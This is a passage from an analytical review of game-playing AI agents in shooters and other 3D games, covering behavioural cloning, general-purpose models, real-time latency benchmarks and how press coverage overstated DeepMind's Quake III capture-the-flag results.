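DeepMind could run 1,920 games of Quake III in parallel, but most commercial shooters are much harder to use for training. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) built an agent for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a very popular 2012 shooter with no programming interface for researchers. The game runs at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics card, compared with 7,000 for Doom on a single processor core. Pearce and Zhu used only one copy of the game. At normal speed, their agent would have needed more than four years to get as much practice as each of DeepMind's FTW agents had.

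They therefore had the agent copy people, in two stages. In the first, a script joined the game's official servers as a spectator, followed whoever was playing best and saved the screen 16 times a second. This produced 5.5 million frames, or 95 hours of play. Spectators can't see which keys a player presses, so Pearce and Zhu wrote rules to infer them from other data, such as the player's speed and ammunition. A drop in ammunition means the player fired. Movement keys are harder to infer, because a player may slow down after releasing a key, bumping into something or switching to a heavier weapon.

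For the second stage, a player in the top 10 per cent recorded 3.3 hours of cleaner examples. The player turned the sound off, covered the radar and used only the actions available to the agent. Pearce and Zhu estimated that without the scraped recordings, the agent would need about 20 hours of expert play to do as well as it did with two.

In both stages, training looked for the network settings θ that minimise

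Σ ℓ(aᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is what the player saw, aᵢ is what the player did, π_θ(oᵢ) is the agent's prediction and ℓ measures the error. The choice of ℓ turned out to matter. When Pearce and Zhu treated mouse movement as a continuous number and used the squared error, the agent steered between two paths instead of taking one. If half the players at a fork turn 100 units left and half turn 100 units right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, which is straight ahead into the wall. Pearce and Zhu instead had the agent choose from 19 horizontal and 13 vertical movements, with smaller steps for fine aiming.

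In tests, the agent played deathmatch on Dust2, the map in its training data. It played in teams of 12 with and against the game's scripted bots, and in teams of 10 with and against people. Its scores are averages over eight ten-minute sessions.

| Player | Kills per minute, medium bots | Kills per death, medium bots | Kills per minute, people | Kills per death, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent after first stage | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
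| Agent after both stages | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Medium bot | 2.41 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Person who rarely plays games | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Casual player | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Top 10 per cent player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

After the first stage, the agent was about as good as a medium-difficulty bot. After both stages, it was clearly better than the bot and close to the casual player. But the top player killed opponents three times as fast as the agent did, so copying a player of that rank did not bring the agent close to that player's level.

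The human scores are rough because each seems to come from one person playing for ten minutes. The casual player made only about 16 kills against people, and a second session could easily have produced 10 or 22. Pearce and Zhu also do not report the opposing players' ranks.

The agent depended heavily on knowing the map. On three unfamiliar maps it made between 0.2 and 0.5 kills a minute. Ten minutes of recorded play on each new map raised this to between 0.7 and 1.0, still well below the 3.72 it managed against medium bots on Dust2. The FTW agents, by contrast, trained on a new map every game. The Counter-Strike agent also had a poor memory. It quickly forgot enemies who went behind cover, and about once in ten minutes it got stuck in a position it could not escape.

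Pearce and Zhu left out the game's main competitive mode, in which teams of five win by eliminating their opponents or completing an objective, such as planting a bomb. They say that succeeding in that mode requires planning long-term strategy, managing the team's money and cooperating with teammates, none of which matters much in deathmatch. The agent also could not hear footsteps or see the radar, which teams use for information. The study showed that copying human play can produce a decent deathmatch player from modest data, but it did not test teamwork.

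### Behaviour trees for thousands of games

Training a separate agent for each game is impractical for a company with a huge catalogue. Tencent's platform Yuan Meng Star hosts tens of millions of user-made games. In *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write policies for shooters on the platform as behaviour trees, which game developers have long used to script bots.

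A behaviour tree arranges rules in order of priority. One kind of branch tries several options until one works, while another runs steps in order and stops if one fails. In a simple example from Xu and colleagues, the agent shoots if it sees an enemy and otherwise moves towards an enemy's location. Small neural networks can carry out individual steps, such as moving to a place without hitting obstacles. The language model writes the tree before the match, so the agent never waits for the model during play.

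After a test match, the language model receives a description of the results, such as kills, deaths and completed objectives, and revises the tree. A second model can process a replay of the match on a top-down map. It rates the team's map control, adaptability, coordination, aggression and progress towards its goals, and its comments also guide the revisions.

For their case study on teamwork, Xu and colleagues repeated this process with an emphasis on coordination. They report "substantial qualitative improvements" in how the agents positioned themselves, covered each other and divided roles. However, they don't say how often the new team beat the old one, so it is unclear whether better coordination helped the team win more matches.

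In a separate experiment, the team's ratings rose on all five measures, including coordination. This is weak evidence because the same model gave both the ratings and the advice. A tree revised on a model's advice will tend to get higher ratings from that model, even if the team plays no better. A few hundred matches between the old and new trees would have been a more convincing test.

Even real improvement would not show that the agents had learned to cooperate, as the FTW agents may have. Xu and colleagues suggest writing one plan for a whole team and then splitting it into a tree for each agent. In such a plan, two agents might go round the sides while a third provides covering fire. The agents could coordinate well without noticing what their teammates are doing, because the plan has already assigned their roles. Such coordination may be all a game company needs, but it wouldn't help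 much with an unfamiliar partner who doesn't follow the plan.

The evidence for "thousands" of games is also hard to check, because Xu and colleagues show only a selection, including two grids of nine games. They say copyright prevented them from presenting more of their internal tests. They report no results against people. The system's clearest advantage is speed of development, since a designer can describe a change in ordinary language and try the new behaviour within minutes.

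### A teammate that talks

In June 2026 the games company KRAFTON began a public test of PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for PUBG: Battlegrounds, a game in which dozens of players land on one map and fight to be the last alive. Ally takes spoken requests, replies aloud, looks for equipment and fights alongside its human partner. NVIDIA supplied much of the underlying software, and two of Ally's developers explained how it works in an interview for NVIDIA's technical blog.

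Ally requests short written descriptions from the game, such as how many bullets it has left or what items are nearby, rather than looking at the screen. A language model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on the player's computer, uses these descriptions to decide what to say and do. A behaviour tree then handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat. KRAFTON also tried larger models on remote servers, but their replies were often too slow.

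A new shooter agent from Tencent divides the work similarly. According to Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*, Jing-Wen Yang of Tencent Games explained that a language model may decide to take the high ground without knowing how to get there safely, or how to aim. This division makes sense for a product, but it makes the language model's own ability harder to judge. If Ally wins a fight, the win is due in large part to the behaviour tree and the information the game supplies. By contrast, the FTW agent had to use a single network to find opponents in an image, aim at them and choose where to go.

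KRAFTON also made the task easier by limiting Ally to a single map and mode. To collect data, the company ran tens of thousands of matches in internet cafes, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. KRAFTON had difficulty defining a good teammate and at first devised its own measure.

The public test ran for two weeks. Its success is hard to judge because researchers have better shared benchmarks for how well an agent plays a well-defined game than for the experience of the people playing it, as Luo and colleagues found in their survey of the field.

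PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends* describes Ally marking an enemy more than 200 metres away, then saying that no enemies were in sight. Later, Ally said a crate of supplies had gone, although it was still there and intact. These mistakes are surprising because the developers designed Ally to check facts with the game before speaking. Ally may have repeated old information, or the game may have given it a description that did not match what the reviewer could see. Access to the game's data did not prevent these errors, though one review can't show how common they were.

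### When winning is no longer the goal

DeepMind judged its agents mainly by whether they won. Pearce and Zhu also wanted an agent that played like a person and was enjoyable to play with. They pointed out that a program that knows where the enemies are can aim perfectly using simple geometry, so a high score alone wouldn't be very interesting.

To measure how human-like the agent's play was, the researchers compared where different players spent their time on the map. They divided the map into a 60 by 60 grid and calculated how much movement it would take to turn one player's pattern into another's. After the first stage of training, the distance between the agent's pattern and that of the people it had copied was 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the scripted bot. An agent can score well on this measure by copying people's bad habits as well as their good ones. The agent also paused in the middle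 of turns, as if its mouse had reached the edge of the pad.

The head of KRAFTON's game AI research told reporters in July 2026 that players dislike bots that are too good (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, on the Korean news site iNews24). KRAFTON is therefore developing versions of Ally that range from a simple substitute for a missing player to a teammate with human-level skill.

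Other developers ask players directly what they enjoy. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes a companion that takes spoken-style commands in the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. Its developers asked 24 regular players to compare it with random human teammates, a companion controlled through a menu wheel, and playing alone. Overall, players most enjoyed playing with the AI companion and the human teammates. They especially liked how the AI companion followed commands, which has little to do with independent judgement. The developers had also chosen people who already knew the companion, so the sample may have favoured it.

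Time spent in the game is another commercial measure, and weaker agents can score better on it. PUBG: Battlegrounds began adding AI opponents to some matches in 2020 and made them slightly worse than the average human player. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players then spent about 50 per cent more time in the game, and team play rose by 28 per cent. The researchers think that beating these opponents gave newer players confidence. Players could not tell which opponents were AI, so beating a bot could feel like beating a person.

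The university's summary doesn't include how the study separated the effect of the bots from other changes in 2020, when pandemic lockdowns kept many people at home. It also doesn't specify whether the bots had learned to play or followed a script. That distinction hardly matters for this purpose, because a simple bot that loses believably could be worth more to the company than an agent that beats everyone.

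On an earnings call on 29 July 2026, KRAFTON's chief executive said that players had responded well to Ally's entertainment value and quality, and that an upgraded version was in development, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*. The company was still considering whether to charge for Ally.

### How far from the best players?

None of the results above comes from matches against professional players. The closest is Pearce and Zhu's comparison of an agent with a player in the top 10 per cent. The two did not play each other, and the agent did much worse. Commercial developers have little reason to arrange a harder test if their customers want a pleasant partner or an opponent they can beat. The lack of such results is therefore poor evidence about how well a learned agent could play if trained to win.

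Researchers do have recordings of much stronger players to learn from. For *X-Ego*, Wang, Hans and Ustun (2025) collected 124 hours of video from 45 professional-level matches of Counter-Strike 2, covering 372 players on a single map. They found the matches through the 100 highest-rated players on FACEIT, a site that arranges competitive games and publishes player ratings. A rating above 3000 puts a player in roughly the top 1 per cent.

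Wang, Hans and Ustun trained networks on the recordings to locate teammates and opponents from one player's view, with the mini-map hidden. They did not build an agent that plays, but their data would suit one because it includes every team member's simultaneous view and a record of their actions. Pearce and Zhu had to guess the players' actions in their scraped recordings, which came from deathmatch, where players have little reason to work together.

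## How well do general-purpose models play first-person games?

DeepMind trained its FTW agent for Quake III, and Pearce and Zhu trained theirs for Counter-Strike. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can play many games without separate training for each. By late 2026, such models could navigate 3D games that were new to them and complete simple tasks. But the most capable ones take seconds to choose an action, and they lose most of their skill when the game doesn't pause while they choose. Very few researchers have tried them in a team shooter.

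### Four tests of transfer

An agent's skill transfers if the agent does well at something outside its training. What such a result proves depends on what was new.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New map | Layout | Rules, goal and controls | FTW agents in mazes kept out of training |
| New mode | Goal, scoring or opponents | The game and its controls | FTW agents playing fetch after training on capture the flag |
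| New game | Appearance, objects and rules | Keyboard and mouse, used in familiar ways | SIMA 2 in a Viking survival game |
| New game with unfamiliar controls | All of these, and what each action does | Very little | ARC-AGI-3, which gives players no instructions |

These steps differ in size. In Atari experiments discussed in Luo and colleagues' survey, a policy could fail when the same game changed mode, which looks like a small step to a person. A new game may be a smaller step than it seems. An agent that has learned to walk up to a tree and chop it down in one survival game can do the same in another without learning new rules.

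DeepMind's FTW agents also played on larger maps and in teams of other sizes. These tests were similar to the ones on new maps. A bigger maze takes longer to cross and a team of four has more players to keep track of, but the agent still receives the same kind of image, chooses from the same actions and has to bring back a flag. Fetch was a stronger test because it removed the opponents, and the agents did well at it without practice.

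In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a 3D world that generates new tasks as well as new maps. Its agents faced changing goals, partners and opponents. An XLand task kept out of training is somewhere between a new mode and a new game, since the goal may be unfamiliar but the agent moves and acts as before. XLand also tested agents with other players, which most later work on general-purpose models has not done.

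Results also depend on whether the agent can practise the new game first. In a zero-shot test, it plays the game with its network unchanged. With fine-tuning, it first trains on a limited amount of play from that game, which makes the test much easier. Researchers report both as results on "unseen" games.

### How one model learns many games

SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen all learned mainly by copying people, but from different kinds of recordings. In *SIMA 2* (2025), DeepMind's SIMA Team describes training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model, on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. For some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, so the instructions always came before the actions. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could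 check. The model takes the screen image as input and produces key presses, mouse movements, written reasoning and replies to the user.

Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in those environments and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. A model can know a lot about a game and still be unable to play it. The training also made the model worse in other areas. SIMA 2 scored 8 per cent lower than the original model on a coding test, 15 per cent lower in maths and almost 20 per cent lower in science.

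ByteDance's *Game-TARS* used far more play, over 20,000 hours from more than 500 games. Some players spoke their thoughts aloud, which taught the model to reason at important moments instead of before every action. The developers also had to stop it from learning to repeat itself. A player who runs down a corridor holds one key for a long time, and more than 90 per cent of the recorded actions were the same as the action before. A model could predict those well and still miss the moment to shoot. The developers therefore minimised

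−Σ ωₜ log P(aₜ | Hₜ), with ωₜ = (1/2)^(kₜ − 1)

where aₜ is the player's action at step t, Hₜ is everything the model has seen and done up to then, and kₜ is the number of steps in a row with that action. If a player runs forward for four steps and then fires, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1. The shot counts as much as the decision to start running.

The developers also varied the controls during training. The key for moving forward might change from W to X, with the new key stated in the instructions, and the recorded mouse movements might be scaled up or down. The model had to read the controls or infer them from the screen, which is good preparation for a game with unfamiliar controls.

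*NitroGen*, from NVIDIA and several universities, uses no language. It is trained on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A separate network reads the buttons, and NitroGen learns to predict them from the game image. It looks at a single frame and produces the next 16 actions. Giving it earlier frames as well did not help, probably because one frame was enough for the action games the researchers chose. Capture the flag requires memory, so one frame would not be enough there.

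### Results in unseen games

NitroGen's best-known result, a gain of up to 52 per cent on unseen games, shows that its earlier training helped it learn a new game, not that it could play one without practice. The researchers left one game out of the original training, then fine-tuned the model on 30 hours of that game and compared it with an identical network trained on those 30 hours alone. In combat tasks from a 3D action role-playing game, the pretrained model's success rate was 52 per cent higher in relative terms, which is equivalent to a rise from 25 to 38 per cent. The gain was 25 per cent for navigation and only 5 per cent for tasks peculiar to that game. None of the test games was a shooter, and the software froze each game while the model chose its actions.

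In ViZDoom, a first-person shooter that Game-TARS had not trained on, it outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were leading general-purpose models of 2025. However, it had trained on other shooters. The other three models are probably weak players, since Gemini did badly in DeepMind's games without special training. The comparison is therefore good evidence that training on controls helps, but only weak evidence that Game-TARS plays ViZDoom well by human standards.

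Researchers built ViZDoom to train agents, but it is now also used to test agents trained elsewhere. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 150 hours of automatically generated play in Minecraft and Roblox, then tested on ViZDoom without any training on Doom.

An agent trained in one game can sometimes play others for hours. The agent in *Lumine* (2025) trained in the role-playing game Genshin Impact, then completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail and 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves without fine-tuning. These are story-driven games in which the player's main opponents are computer-controlled.

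Nearly all the opponents in this work were computer-controlled. SIMA 2 fought spiders, zombies and skeletons in Minecraft, and NitroGen fought bosses and other enemies. The held-out tests of SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen did not require an agent to coordinate with a teammate or adapt to a human opponent. SIMA 2 takes instructions from a person, but following a request to find a campfire is much simpler than judging whether a teammate needs help.

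### SIMA 2 and first-time players

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games it had kept out of the model's training, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two.

For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games but not Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the controls and main rules. The team counted only their first attempts, because people were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. The participants succeeded on roughly 19 per cent of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial ability to generalise was approaching that of a person playing these games for the first time.

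The team also warned against over-interpreting the comparison, because people more often ran out of time, while agents more often explored badly. In the games that SIMA 2 had trained on, some tasks allowed only three seconds, and experienced players did better without the time limits. A beginner's low score may therefore partly reflect the time it takes to find the right key.

ASKA is a fairer test than Minecraft. The web is full of writing about Minecraft, so Gemini had probably learned a lot about it before SIMA 2 played it, while ASKA first became available in June 2024. The comparison also stops just as people start to improve. SIMA 2 can improve too, but only with more training. In one experiment, Gemini scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts at a fixed set of ASKA tasks, and repeated training on those attempts raised SIMA 2's scores above the threshold for success.

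Combat remained one of SIMA 2's weaker skills even in familiar games. The SIMA Team gives the example of hunting a deer, which requires a quiet approach, a quick attack and often a chase with split-second decisions. Most of the play in a shooter requires similar skills.

The best models came fairly close to beginners in a newer comparison, *Game2Player* (2026). On average, 15 people playing a collection of downloadable games for the first time made 69.4 per cent of the possible progress. The strongest closed models, which their developers don't release for others to run, made about 60 per cent. The result doesn't show how the models would compare with practised players.

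### Controls transfer further than worlds

NitroGen's uneven gains fit a broader pattern. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the model size. More data made the models better in the worlds they trained on. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved their play in related worlds, but helped little in very different ones.

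Early in training, the models improved at using the controls, which helped them across many worlds. Later they learned more about particular worlds and their rules, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

This suggests that a model new to a team shooter could already be able to run, turn and aim, but might not know that its team's flag has to be at its base before it can score. A model that understands language could read that rule, but acting on it at the right time, with opponents in the way, is a separate skill. Tests of transfer have so far provided little evidence about that skill.

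### When the game keeps running

Many tests pause the game while a model works out its next action, and several groups have measured how much difference this makes.

Luo and colleagues describe a comparison by the developers of Gamer, an agent trained on about 2,400 hours of play from many games. On four public game benchmarks, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 34.5 points to 17.6 when the games kept running instead of pausing. The average score of a small version of Gamer fell by 4.4 points to 29.5. These averages cover many kinds of games, so they don't measure skill at shooters specifically.

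*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) describes 100 minigames, each with two versions that have the same goals, controls and difficulty and differ only in timing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 66.0 per cent of the games without time pressure and 9.0 per cent in real time.

| Test | Model | Without time pressure | In real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four public benchmarks, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
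| Four public benchmarks, average score | Small version of Gamer | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| 100 minigames, share solved | GPT-6 Astra | 66.0% | 9.0% |

The ranking of models can reverse, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gamer. Pan, Li and colleagues found the same in *The World Won't Wait* (2026), using their benchmark, RealtimeBench. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for each response, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

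None of these six types is a first-person shooter. They include versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris, and the models receive written descriptions instead of images. The closest to a shooter is River, in which the player steers and shoots. In real time, Sol scored 0.10 on River and Jev scored 8.63. RealtimeBench is good evidence about how slow decisions hurt play, but it doesn't test whether a model can spot an opponent in a doorway. Quick responses were not enough for a high score, since the best of the 13 models averaged 16.62.

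Faster computers alone may not solve the problem. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested 12 leading models on 50 game and web tasks, and the best model succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time in real time. Large gaps remained when the benchmark used a clock that did not depend on the speed of each company's servers. More reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

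The most direct comparison for shooters comes from Doom. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) describes a tiny model that outplayed large language models while running on a laptop. The tiny model chose an action in 31 milliseconds, about the length of one Doom frame. The large models took between 646 milliseconds and 13.3 seconds, or roughly 23 to 465 frames. An older study cited in the paper found that a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced human players' accuracy in first-person shooters by 35 per cent.

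Slow models can still win if their opponents are also slow. *OmniGameArena* (2026) counted each model's thinking time against the game clock. GPT-5.5 still had the highest head-to-head win rate of the four models tested this way, although it thought for about 16 seconds at a time and the others for 4 to 7.

### A team shooter in real time

ROAR, a multiplayer shooter that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closest to testing these models in the kind of game DeepMind used. Each model controls one character, sees the arena in first person and receives a written description of the game's state. The models can't talk to each other. In the cooperative level, four characters collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. In the team level, two pairs fight until one pair is dead.

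The table shows scores from 0 to 1 in the cooperative level. In real time, the game advanced in steps of either 250 or 40 milliseconds, whether or not the model had produced an action.

| Player | Typical response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
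| Scripted bot | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini scored more than twice as much as the scripted bot when it had unlimited time, but the bot beat every model in real time. Gemini's shooting accuracy across all levels combined fell from 82 per cent with unlimited time to 23 per cent in real time, because a target had often moved by the time Gemini fired.

This collapse is partly due to how the test is set up. Each decision lasts for one step, and the character then stands still until the next decision arrives. With a response time of 3.2 seconds, Gemini could act about 93 times in a five-minute game, compared with 4,500 times for the FTW agent. In the faster version, Gemini's character was motionless for about 99 per cent of the time, which made it an easy target for the turrets. A person can keep running while thinking. Pan and colleagues' benchmark is closer to this, because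 the last control stays in force while a model thinks.

Wang and colleagues argue that cooperation is especially sensitive to delay because teammates have to coordinate their actions. But their single-player level suggests that slowness alone caused most of the drop in performance. In that level, a similar game without teammates, Gemini's score still fell from 0.93 to 0.16. The drop was somewhat steeper with teammates, so the need to coordinate may have added to it.

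The researchers also had one model control all four characters. This improved cooperation when the game waited for each response, but responses took about 1.5 times as long, and most of the benefit disappeared in the fastest version of the game.

In the team level, Gemini's score fell only from 0.85 to 0.63, but its opponents were other models with the same problem. The study included no human players and used models without their extended reasoning, and stronger models had come out by the time it appeared. It shows how much delay can lower the score of a model that directly controls a character, but it doesn't establish how well the best available system could play.

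### Unfamiliar games without a clock

The same generation of models does very well at unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of these games with no written instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do, work out the goal and then reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading models at the time scored under 1 per cent.

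By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The standard scores are the fairer comparison between the two models.

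ARC-AGI-3 is harder in one respect than any of DeepMind's tests of the FTW agent, because that agent always knew its controls and had practised its goal throughout training. But a player in ARC-AGI-3 never has to aim at a moving opponent or help a teammate, and taking a minute to think doesn't make a good move any worse. The contrast with GPT-6 Astra's 9.0 per cent on real-time minigames suggests that the main obstacle for such models is now acting in time rather than working out a new game.

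### A slow planner and a fast controller

A common remedy is to divide the work. A large model, the planner, looks at the game every few seconds and sets a goal, such as "recover our flag". A smaller, faster program, the controller, turns and moves the character several times a second until a new goal arrives. KRAFTON built its PUBG teammate this way.

DeepMind tried the same arrangement, with Gemini Pro directing SIMA 2. At intervals, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary language and writes a summary that serves as its own memory. Such a memory would be useful in a long match. In one demonstration, the pair built a campfire by following a diagram.

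Luo and colleagues describe a stronger test of such a pairing, using a system called TaskFrame. In Minecraft, its planner and controller succeeded in 51 per cent of combat tasks on average, compared with 31 per cent for an earlier single model. Both systems did well at mining, so the gain came in combat, where timing matters more. The systems also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from dividing the work between a planner and a controller.

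The controller can also be a program that the planner writes during play. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol writes small controllers that keep acting while it thinks. It won 68.6 per cent of its attempts at real-time browser games, against 38.3 per cent when different software connected the same model to the games. A poor score in real time may therefore reflect the connecting software as much as the model.

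Pan and colleagues used the slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only between games. It studied Jev's mistakes, tried corrections in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions for the next game. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score in real-time play rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and its score on River nearly tripled. DeepMind's professional testers prepared for their games on the fixed map in a similar way.

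Agents can make a lot of progress as a team by writing programs if they don't have to aim or steer. Luo and colleagues report that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters in Minecraft and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours. This was a single run on the Easy setting. The agents acted through a programming library instead of a keyboard and mouse, and they had no human opponents.

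In a team shooter, the planner's goals can go out of date quickly. If a teammate touches the stolen flag a second after the planner orders its recovery, the controller may run across the map needlessly unless it can notice the change and drop the order. The best available evidence from matches between teams comes from Hösch and colleagues, who had a language model direct their agents. Human teams won most of the matches, even though the agents did not have to find anyone in an image.

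## How do such results become milestones?

To become a milestone, a result has to fit into a sentence that people can repeat. Between July 2018 and the end of 2019, DeepMind, journalists and the AI Index all wrote such sentences about the capture-the-flag agent. Most left out conditions of the test, and some described the human players in the tournament as much better than they were.

### What DeepMind claimed

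In the abstract of their 2018 preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues claim that an agent can reach human level at capture the flag in Quake III using only the screen image and game points. They tested this claim in a tournament. In the abstract's last sentence, they make a much larger claim, that the results are "a significant jump in the capabilities of artificial agents" and bring the field closer to human-level intelligence. They had no test for this, since the study covered one game and had no way of measuring the distance to human-level intelligence.

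DeepMind's public announcement ended more cautiously than its research paper. Valentine, in *AI achieves "human-level performance" in Quake III Arena*, quoted the announcement's conclusion that the work shows the potential of multi-agent training to advance AI, which Jaderberg and colleagues repeated in their 2019 blog post. In the *Science* abstract, they mention the tournament first and claim human-level performance in one mode of one game. They wrote in the preprint that their training method "should be applicable" to a wide variety of multi-agent systems, but changed this to "could be applicable" in the 2019 text quoted by PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF*. Both papers still have "games" in their titles, although the tournament used only one game.

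DeepMind was also inconsistent about how much it had changed the game. In the 2019 blog post, Jaderberg and colleagues call Quake III "aesthetically modified" and say that all its mechanics are the same. In the preprint's supplement, they say this only of the "core" mechanics. The tournament version may be a good test, but it differs from the game that Quake players know. Players had a single gadget for tagging, equivalent to one of Quake III's weapons, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues describe the full game in the blog post as having more gadgets and pickups.

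### From the paper to the headline

Headlines tended to present results from 40 people as if they applied to all of humanity. The headline of Kelleher (2018), *DeepMind’s AI Is Now Beating Humans at Quake*, also included the claim that winning at Go "wasn't terrifying enough". In 2019, MIT Technology Review wrote that AI programs could "team up to beat us too", and The New York Times also used "us" in its headline.

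The strongest wording was in HotHardware's *DeepMind's Crazy Good AI Is Now Demolishing Human Players In Quake III*. The article itself claims only that the agent can play as well as "an actual person". Both descriptions have some basis, since an average lead of 16 flags in five minutes is a demolition and DeepMind itself used the term "human-level". That term understates how well the agents did against the people DeepMind tested, though it is too strong a claim about people in general. It also led to Slashdot's odd headline, *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III* (2018).

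Other outlets got the human group wrong. PCGamesN ran the headline *Google trained AI for four years to beat the best Quake 3 players* and put the agents far above "the most competent humans". Life.ru told Russian readers in *Искусственный интеллект научили обыгрывать людей в Quake III* that the AI played as well as professional gamers. The human players in DeepMind's tournament were not professionals. The confusion may have come from the preprint, which mentions Quake's "thriving professional scene" and the "professional games testers" who took part in a separate study.

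An AFP story on NDTV shows how easily the two are confused. It opens by warning professional gamers that machines may soon take their jobs, then presents the testers as the agents' opponents and doesn't mention the tournament with 40 people.

Valentine was more careful, putting "human-level performance" in quotation marks, giving the number of players and limiting the claim to people "in the group". But the article wrongly says that the agents learned from matches against humans, when they trained only with each other.

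The table shows which conditions survived in several accounts. A dash means that the account leaves the condition out.

| Account | Modified game | Two players a side | Five-minute games | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstract | – | – | – | "Strong human players" |
| DeepMind's 2019 blog post | Yes | – | Yes | 40 players, with average and strong groups |
| AI Index entry, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | – | – | "Strong human players" |
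| Valentine | – | – | – | 40 players |
| HotHardware | – | – | – | "Human players" |
| NDTV | Yes | – | – | Professional games testers |
| Life.ru | – | Yes | Yes | Professional gamers (wrong) |

Journalists aren't solely to blame for this, since DeepMind's own abstract omits the first three conditions. None of the accounts in the table mentions that players had only one weapon. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* comes closest, calling the game a "stripped-down version".

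Omitting that games lasted five minutes matters little, because few readers would think differently of the result if they knew. Omitting that the game was simplified matters more, because DeepMind's agents did not dominate in the full game. The most serious omission is which group of humans the agents were compared with, because the whole claim depends on that comparison.

### How an error entered the literature

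The two professional testers won consistently after six hours on one fixed map but won only 25 per cent of games when the map kept changing.

In their 2025 review of multi-agent learning in video games, Li and colleagues report that the testers had six hours to find a winning strategy on a complex map and won only 25 per cent of their games. This account combines the map from one test with the score from the other, which makes the agents' clearest defeat look like a victory. A reader would conclude that the agents had withstood a deliberate search for weaknesses.

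The preprint's main text makes this mistake easy. Jaderberg and colleagues report only the second result there, with the words "even after twelve hours of practice". They don't mention that there were two tests on different maps, and "even after" suggests that 25 per cent was the testers' best result. The six hours and the complex map appear only in the supplement, in a paragraph that ends with the 25 per cent figure. Someone who knows that figure from the main text and skims the supplement for details could easily attach it to the wrong map.

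An accurate quotation can still mislead if the original sentence is incomplete. In 2019, PC Gamer and AFP quoted the sentence about twelve hours correctly, but their readers learned only that the testers had lost. IEEE Spectrum also reported the testers' win because its writer had used the supplement, which was available to the press. One more clause in the main text, such as "although they won consistently on a map they had studied for six hours", would have prevented the omission.

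Li and colleagues' review contains another mistake in an agent's favour. It says OpenAI's Dota 2 agent beat the world champions in 2018 at The International, the game's biggest event. The agent didn't beat them until 2019. Two errors in one review don't show that reviews generally exaggerate, but people often cite a review instead of the original paper, so its errors can spread further than a newspaper's.

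### Who keeps the lists

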